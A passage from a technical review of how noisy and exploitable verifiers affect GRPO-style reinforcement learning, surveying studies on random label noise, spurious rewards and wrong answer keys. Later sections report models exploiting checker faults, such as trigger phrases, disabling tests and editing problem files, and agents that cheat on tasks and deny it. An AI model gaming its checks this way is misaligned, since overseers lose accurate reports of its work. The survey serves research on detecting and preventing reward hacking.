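and because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Correct responses earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so in a large group their average GRPO advantages differ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-q}{\sigma}-\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

This gap pushes the policy toward correct answers. If half of the responses to a problem are wrong, and the checker accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, then $J=0.5$, $q=0.55$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}\approx0.497$, so the gap is about 1.0. A perfect checker on the same problem has $J=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, so the gap is 2.0 and the push is about twice as strong.

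In the limit of very small updates, and with just one right and one wrong answer to choose from, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the policy sometimes gets the problem right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. When $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero nothing moves except by the luck of sampling. Below zero, correct answers die out instead. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of training: any checker with a positive $J$ leads to the same end point, and a noisier one takes longer.

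They estimate the delay at about $1/J$, so a $J$ of 0.5 should double the number of steps. Their formula gives that figure when half of the answers are wrong, but the delay grows as the model improves, so noise slows training most on problems the model has nearly mastered. With 10 per cent of answers wrong, the gap is 3.3 for the perfect checker and about 1.2 for the noisy one. With 1 per cent wrong, the gaps are 10 and 1.2. The perfect checker then gives almost every response the same reward, and dividing by a tiny $\sigma$ magnifies the few remaining failures. The noisy checker still rejects a fifth of the correct answers, which keeps $\sigma$ large.

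### What the theory assumes

The calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. If they depend on wording or layout, the model can learn to trigger them, and they do much more harm than you would expect from their frequency. The policy must also sometimes produce a correct answer, or there is nothing to reinforce. Finally, the rollouts must be fresh and the updates small, so that clipping has a negligible effect.

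The promise of an unchanged end point also fails if training uses a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}=-\kappa\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's share of wrong answers, and $\kappa$ is the strength of learning relative to the penalty. With $\kappa=10$ and a reference model that is wrong half the time, a perfect checker lowers the share of wrong answers to about 7 per cent. The noisy checker from the example lowers it only to about 17 per cent, and more training doesn't remove the difference.

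To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts each and no KL penalty. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as the truth and flipped them at random to set the error rate, with five runs per setting. The table shows pass@1 on 594 held-out problems after 1,410 updates. Before training, the model scored about 12.8 per cent.

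| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to test the claim about the end point, since every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is steeper than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer responses, and that their software gave a reward of 0 to any response that hit the length limit, which would have lowered $J$ further.

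The two runs at $J=0.3$ differ because $\sigma$ depends on the kind of error as well as on $J$. On a problem that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the checker that wrongly rejects produces a gap of 1.56, and the one that wrongly accepts produces 0.68. In groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60 respectively, because the checker that wrongly rejects often gives the whole group a reward of 0. According to the formula, the checker that wrongly accepts produces the larger gap once the model solves more than half of its attempts. As long as both kinds of error are random, false positives therefore do more harm than false negatives on hard problems and less harm on easy ones.

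Checkers used in practice usually have a $J$ well above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.50.

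The other experiments with random errors that Gupta and Joshi collect fit the formula less well. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still climbed from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, although the average $J$ was still 0.4. In a second study, reversing up to 15 per cent of whole groups of rollouts lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that reversing a whole group of wrong responses changes nothing, because the rewards are still all equal, while individual errors make the rewards unequal and create a false signal. Among eight wrong responses, a 10 per cent error rate produces at least one false reward 57 per cent of the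 time. In a third study, which used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains from rewards assigned by coin toss, which has a $J$ of 0 and so, by this theory, should teach a model nothing. (The lead author is Rulin Shao, not the Zhihong Shao of DeepSeekMath.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had given extra pre-training in mathematics, for 300 steps with GRPO, and changed only the reward rule.

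| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The commonest of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the prescribed box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains were also much smaller on problems newer than the models. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the rewards other than ground truth changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

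Shao and colleagues first looked at habits from pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python when solving problems, even though it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent of its answers or more. Prompting the model to write code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its scores. But writing code more often can't explain the whole gain. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, moving from 65 to 90 per cent code would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6 per cent, about 8 of the 21 points.

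Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though random advantages push each token up as often as down. In their February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attributed this to GRPO's clipping rule. With a band of 20 per cent, the rule stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved 20 per cent in either direction. A token that started at 0.9 can never rise that far, because no probability exceeds 1, so the rule cancels some of its downward pushes and none of its upward ones. A token that started at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so it loses upward pushes as well. Over many updates, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. Lambert, a co-author, says in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the team also tried random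 rewards without clipping, and that the outcome supported this account. Rad and colleagues' theory omits this effect because it assumes updates too small for clipping to matter.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it finds the clipping bias too small to act as a learning signal, reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and attributes those gains to the strength of the starting model.

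Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen reproduced none exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly.

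Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in anyone's training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable without any reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. This shows that spurious rewards don't help Qwen on every task. But long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so the experiment can't fully separate memorised answers from habits that suit competition mathematics. Lambert suggests that Qwen may have trained on the test questions with different numbers in them, which would fall between those two explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that, in its account, switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. However, it counts any question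 that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

Some of the gain may come from format alone. The pre-training data for Qwen's base models did not include the chat template, a set of fixed markers around the user's question. Wu and colleagues found that adding the template greatly lowers the models' scores on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent benefit of training is restoring the score they had without it. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

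Several of these causes could be acting together, and no experiment has yet separated their effects. Whichever are responsible, a rise in Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score is poor evidence that a reward contained useful information. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and comparing any new reward with a spurious one as a control.

### Wrong answers in the key

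Most rule-based checkers make systematic errors rather than random flips, because a rule gives the same response the same verdict every time. A mistake in the answer key therefore affects every rollout for that problem. The formula for the gap still shows what happens within one problem. Suppose the policy answers correctly 50 per cent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 30 per cent of the time.

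| What the checker does | TPR | FPR | J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Flips 20% of verdicts at random | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the common wrong answer as its key | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Uses a key that the policy never produces | 0 | 0 | 0 | No update |
| Reverses every verdict | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.0 |

If 30 per cent of the answer keys in a training set are wrong, the average $J$ may still be well above zero, but no single problem has that average value. Training reinforces correct answers on most problems and wrong answers on some. The outcome then depends on how far learning on one problem carries over to another, which a theory that treats each problem separately can't predict.

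Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first checked the supposedly incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards* and found that at least 16.4 per cent were right. The labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own apparent mistakes on a set of mathematics problems. In some cases the original key gave only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker had missed an equivalent form. Of the first 20 labels they examined, 8 were right. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using math-verify, and had GPT-5 judge the labels that still did not match. A manual check of 100 cases found no errors in the final judgments.

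Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with GRPO and compared it with the same model trained on clean labels. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on the AMC, an easier contest that feeds into AIME. In the original study, the gap on MATH-500 was only 5 points. Zhu and Kang's wrong-label model also did no better than one rewarded merely for putting an answer in the box. This suggests that the remaining benefit of wrong labels comes from training the model to finish and present an answer, which a response must do before it can match any label.

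The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Training had made it more consistent but had not enabled it to solve more problems. Its average training reward was 149 per cent higher than with clean labels, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make, and its entropy was 9 per cent lower.

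Labels drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000 did much more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A policy seldom matches such a label, but when 1 rollout in 16 does, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, which may be why rare chance matches could do so much harm.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified algorithms with half of the labels wrong:

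- Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.
- TIS caps the importance-sampling weights.
- DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal and allows larger upward changes in probability.
- SAPO adapts its clipping to the advantage.
- PGFC corrects the update using the checker's error rates.

None of them beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO on clean labels. Such corrections adjust the reward to $(r-\mathrm{FPR})/J$, which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. PGFC, a variant that needs only the false-negative rate, failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every problem, but here half of the problems had a $J$ of 1 and the other half had a negative $J$.

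Zhu and Kang's last experiment used mistakes that people had made in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with queries in the language SQL that are supposed to answer them. They sampled 600 training questions. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and 372 were corrected. They trained five models, from 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a benchmark whose own errors had been fixed. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected data. PGFC did not reliably help here either. This is the most direct evidence that errors in real data matter, though 62 per cent is an unusually high error rate and 600 examples is a small training set.

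### Why some models tolerate more than others

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance for the same kind of error. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems, and replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30 per cent wrong labels, most combinations of model and subject did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen kept most of its gains in mathematics and science even with 70 per cent wrong labels. Llama deteriorated in those subjects once 50 per cent of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles.

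This conflicts less with Zhu and Kang than the two titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's losses also start small, at 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels, and reach 9.8 points only when every label is wrong. They conclude from the steady decline that no level of noise is safe, while Rahman and colleagues conclude from a similar curve that training is robust to low levels of noise. Some of the "wrong" labels in Rahman and colleagues' experiment may also have been right, because a correct answer in a form that the checker rejects will often be the most frequent rejected answer. Zhu and Kang found this flaw in the earlier labels.

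The differences between models are harder to explain by labelling. Rahman and colleagues noticed that the less tolerant models also reached their maximum training reward fastest. In a separate test with only eight training problems, Llama3.2-3B got within 1 per cent of its maximum after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302, yet Qwen improved far more on new problems. With noisy labels in mathematics, Llama was memorising answers, so its training reward rose almost equally fast whether the labels were right or wrong.

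Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the cause. In mathematics, Llama instead lacked what Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning that the steps of a response support its final answer. Using a language model as the judge, they found that many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not justify them. To test whether this could be fixed, they gave the Llama3.2-3B base model further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. With 70 per cent wrong labels, this version improved substantially during reinforcement learning, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama did not improve at all. Neither part of the preparation was enough without the other. Tolerance for wrong labels therefore depends partly on the model, and developers can increase it before reinforcement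 learning begins.

### Labels the model can and cannot reproduce

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of wrong label that other studies had grouped together. An inactive label is a wrong answer that the policy never produces, so all rollouts get a reward of 0 and the problem is wasted. An active label is a wrong answer that the policy sometimes produces, so training reinforces it.

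They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of each kind. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8 per cent. The OLR columns show the effect of Online Label Refinement, a repair method.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, OLR | Active | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
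| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With 90 per cent inactive labels, only 80 problems had usable answers, but the model still gained more than 11 points. The same share of active labels left it worse than before training. At 10 per cent, active labels already lowered the score by 6 points more than inactive ones, a larger loss than Zhu and Kang or Rahman and colleagues found at that level. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues kept drawing active labels from the policy's current mistakes during training, so the labels kept matching errors it was still making, while the other two studies fixed their labels in advance. The scores also don't fall steadily as the share of these labels rises (with active labels, OLR scored higher at 50 per cent than at 30), so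 differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The repair method relies on something Yang and colleagues saw early in training. With half of the labels wrong, the policy's most common answer became more accurate at nearly the same pace on the mislabelled problems as on the others, and only later did the mislabelled ones fall behind. Problems share the model's parameters, so what it learns from good labels helps on the bad ones too. Their analysis puts the highest share of wrong labels at which this still works at

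$$\rho_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n},$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly learning carries over from one to the other. If the advantages are equal and $\gamma$ is 0.5, correct answers keep gaining ground as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The result also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key.

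OLR lets training run for about five passes through the data and, on each pass, records the policy's most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that gave it. It replaces the label with that answer if the answer has also been the most common over the whole history and its share is rising by more than a set amount per pass. A threshold of 0.05 works best. Suppose a problem is labelled 12, and the policy answers 15 in 30, 38, 45, 50 and 56 per cent of its rollouts over five passes. The fitted slope is 0.064, which is above the threshold, so 15 becomes the new label.

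In the run with 50 per cent active labels, more than 90 per cent of the answers OLR selected were correct, and removing either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Averaged over all noise levels, OLR added 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. It also beat training on majority answers alone, which reached 36.9 per cent, so even an answer key that is half wrong contains useful information. With 90 per cent active labels, though, the model trained with OLR reached only 25.1 per cent, about where it had started. OLR can replace a label only with the policy's own most common answer, which is likely to be wrong when nine in ten labels reward mistakes.

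## What happens when the checker's errors are systematic and the model finds them?

A random error is equally likely for any response of a given quality, so the policy can't learn to trigger or avoid it. A systematic error depends on some recognisable feature of the response, such as a phrase, a layout or a change to the test file. Training can make the policy produce that feature more often, which raises the checker's error rate even though the checker hasn't changed.

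Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain phrase. The policy writes the phrase in 10 per cent of its responses, all of them wrong, and gets 20 per cent of its other responses right. The checker then accepts about 12 per cent of wrong responses, so $J$ is 0.88, and the theory of random errors predicts slightly slower learning. But responses with the phrase get a reward of 1 and the others average 0.2, so GRPO makes the phrase more common. If it spreads to 90 per cent of responses and nothing else changes, $J$ is still positive, at 0.08, and the average reward rises from 0.28 to 0.92, but the share of correct responses falls from 18 to 2 per cent.

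### When an error is worth exploiting

Two conditions have to hold before training can exploit such an error. The policy must sometimes produce the feature, or there is nothing to reinforce, and the feature must pay better than honest attempts. Let $c_t$ be the share of responses with the feature that are correct, $w$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response with the feature, and $c_0$ the share of other responses that are correct. If the checker makes no other errors, the feature pays better when

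$$c_t + (1-c_t)\,w > c_0.$$

The right-hand side grows as the model learns the task, so a feature that raises reward at first may stop doing so later. That helps only if some rollouts still lack the feature. Once every rollout in a group has it and gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the policy away from it.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a checker to see which ones do lasting damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for up to 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions, with four rollouts per question. An exact checker measured true accuracy but gave no rewards in the faulty runs. The table shows pass@1 on 500 further questions.

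| Checker used as the reward | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
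| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Gupta and Joshi describe the "python" error as driving pass@1 from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, but in the original these are the final scores of two separate runs. The model that ended at 0.6 per cent had started at about 20.

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed it down. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Systematic false acceptances did lasting harm, and the extent depended on what else the model wrote with the rewarded word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it at the start and went on reasoning mostly correctly, so accuracy levelled off once every response earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed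 by an invented output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a feature. Take the $n$ sampled responses that have the feature, and let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the advantages they would get from the exact checker. The conditional advantage is their average,

$$C=\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_n}{n}.$$

A positive value means that responses with the feature are better than average. A separate OLMo model was then trained for each of 51 three-word phrases and rewarded for any response that contained the phrase. Four of the 51 show the pattern.

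| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for using it ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" earned the same reward and was also linked to wrong answers, but the model gradually stopped using it. A feature that is rewarded and linked to wrong answers therefore does not always spread during training. A phrase that appears in 5.9 per cent of responses is absent from about 78 per cent of groups of four, and in those groups the model is learning only to add.

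An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. The effect also depended on how often the trigger was rewarded. When the "python" trigger worked only 80 per cent of the time, the original Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the policy did not exploit the trigger and training was almost normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage comes from the exact checker and doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely reason is that solving the problems came to produce more reward, since a model that gets 85 per cent of its sums right is rewarded more often than one that relies on a trigger that works half the time.

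The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much its errors would harm the model. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

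Models find faults in the checker that nobody planted, as well as those planted in arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a language model as the checker in which 94 per cent of responses became the same stock opening. They also cite another study in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### Hacking inherited from the starting model

Training can also reward wrong answers without making the model any more inclined to cheat. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy for a reward $r$ is

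$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A correct answer and a wrongly accepted one both have $r=1$, so training raises the probability of both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. If a model begins with 30 per cent correct answers, 10 per cent accepted errors and 60 per cent rejected answers, then training that eliminates the rejected answers leaves 75 per cent correct answers and 25 per cent accepted errors. Accepted errors have become more common, but they are still a quarter of the accepted answers.

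Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found something close to this with ordinary unit tests. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 problems in every run, with rewards based on the original tests in five runs and on the extended tests in the other five. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, including the rule that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

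The group with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more training reward but finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out problems (90 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind). Both groups improved on the starting model. The share of rewards that went to false positives did not grow during training. Before training, the models already produced the same wrong outputs, and their samples predicted which problems would reward false positives (rank correlation 0.80). Results were similar in two other model families.

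The extra reward overstates how much wrong code the weak tests accepted. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives in the main experiment and confirmed that about 48 per cent were wrong programs. In the others, the extra tests were often at fault. The experiment can't rule out a small loss. It also covers only small models and short runs, though a continuation to 800 steps showed no growth either.

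### Hacking amplified by training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models a more general way to cheat. The task is to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, but the model can edit both the problem file and the file that tests the answer. The reward is 1 whenever the tests pass. A separate check against the original problem, not used in training, shows whether the model solved it.

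Only two of eight models learned to cheat when training started from the standard release. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2 per cent) were cheats. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started cheating within about 100 steps. By the final evaluation they cheated in more than 96 per cent of responses, and their real performance had deteriorated.

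The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, changed the problem into one it could solve. Llama3.1-8B barely cheated even after seeing the examples, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. In a further experiment, one of these, Llama3.2-3B, reached about 80 per cent when cheats made up 5 per cent or more of a smaller fine-tuning set.

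A hack that goes from almost never to almost always can't be explained by a constant ratio. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the ratio shifts, assuming very small updates and a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the parameter changes that most directly raise the probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Then $q$ grows when

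$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when the change that turns rejected responses into correct ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so the more common a hack already is, the more this term helps it spread. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when hacks made up 10 per cent of accepted responses at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30 per cent, and fell from the beginning when they made up 50 per cent. Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. After training, 99.4 per cent of the model's answers were accepted and 2.2 per cent were correct.

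### Errors that many problems share

The two accounts could both be right if they describe different kinds of error. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is useless on the next, while disabling the tests works on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this difference matters by training a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant.

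Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5 per cent when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, it averaged 16 per cent, but the ten runs ended between 2 and 56 per cent. The effect was much clearer under GRPO with sampled rollouts, where the share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points when all problems shared one. Sharing a wrong answer made no difference when each problem had its own copy of the network.

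All problems normally train the same parameters, so each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. In a simplified analysis, the wrong answer gains on the right one roughly when

$$u_{\mathrm{eff}}>\bar V,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average acceptance rate. To find $u_{\mathrm{eff}}$, take all the probability the model gives to the wrong answer across the problems, weight it by how strongly each problem influences the others, and work out what fraction falls on problems that accept it. If $u_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 0.5, the wrong answer spreads while the model passes 40 per cent of the time and retreats once it passes 60 per cent. The analysis leaves out other effects of about the same size, so it can suggest a direction but can't predict the final rate.

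Li and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the earlier disagreement, though nobody has measured $u_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in the larger models. It fits the main results well. On the MBPP problem that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas the cheating Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* converged on a single trick. It doesn't explain why Llama3.1-8B didn't adopt a trick that worked everywhere, so the starting model matters too. Inheritance is the safer assumption only when errors are scattered. An agent that can access its own tests has a shortcut that works on many tasks, which Zhang's small models didn't have when writing short functions.

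### Why it matters beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt to sabotage code. Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks. When the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

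That last result suggests that misalignment spreads because the model associates cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. If so, a wrong program that looks like an honest attempt should carry less of this risk than a deliberate edit to the tests, a distinction Zhang also draws. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often such misalignment arises unprompted.

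Developers would like to know which traits a training run is favouring before those traits become common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Conditional advantage is a narrower measure of the same kind, limited to one phrase and one task.

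Cheating rates vary widely among released models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent. The InternetUA news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates ranging from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent and Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent. The measure covers more than fooling a checker. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using.

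Low scores on one set of scenarios don't guarantee honesty on another. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Both sets of tests measure finished models, so neither shows which part of training produced the behaviour.

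### Remedies during training

The most direct warning sign is a growing gap between reward and correctness. In the example of the rewarded phrase, the gap grows from 10 to 90 percentage points. Measuring it requires information from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no analysis of the prompts, responses and rewards can reveal whether the checker has accepted wrong responses, because the data would look the same if every accepted response were correct.

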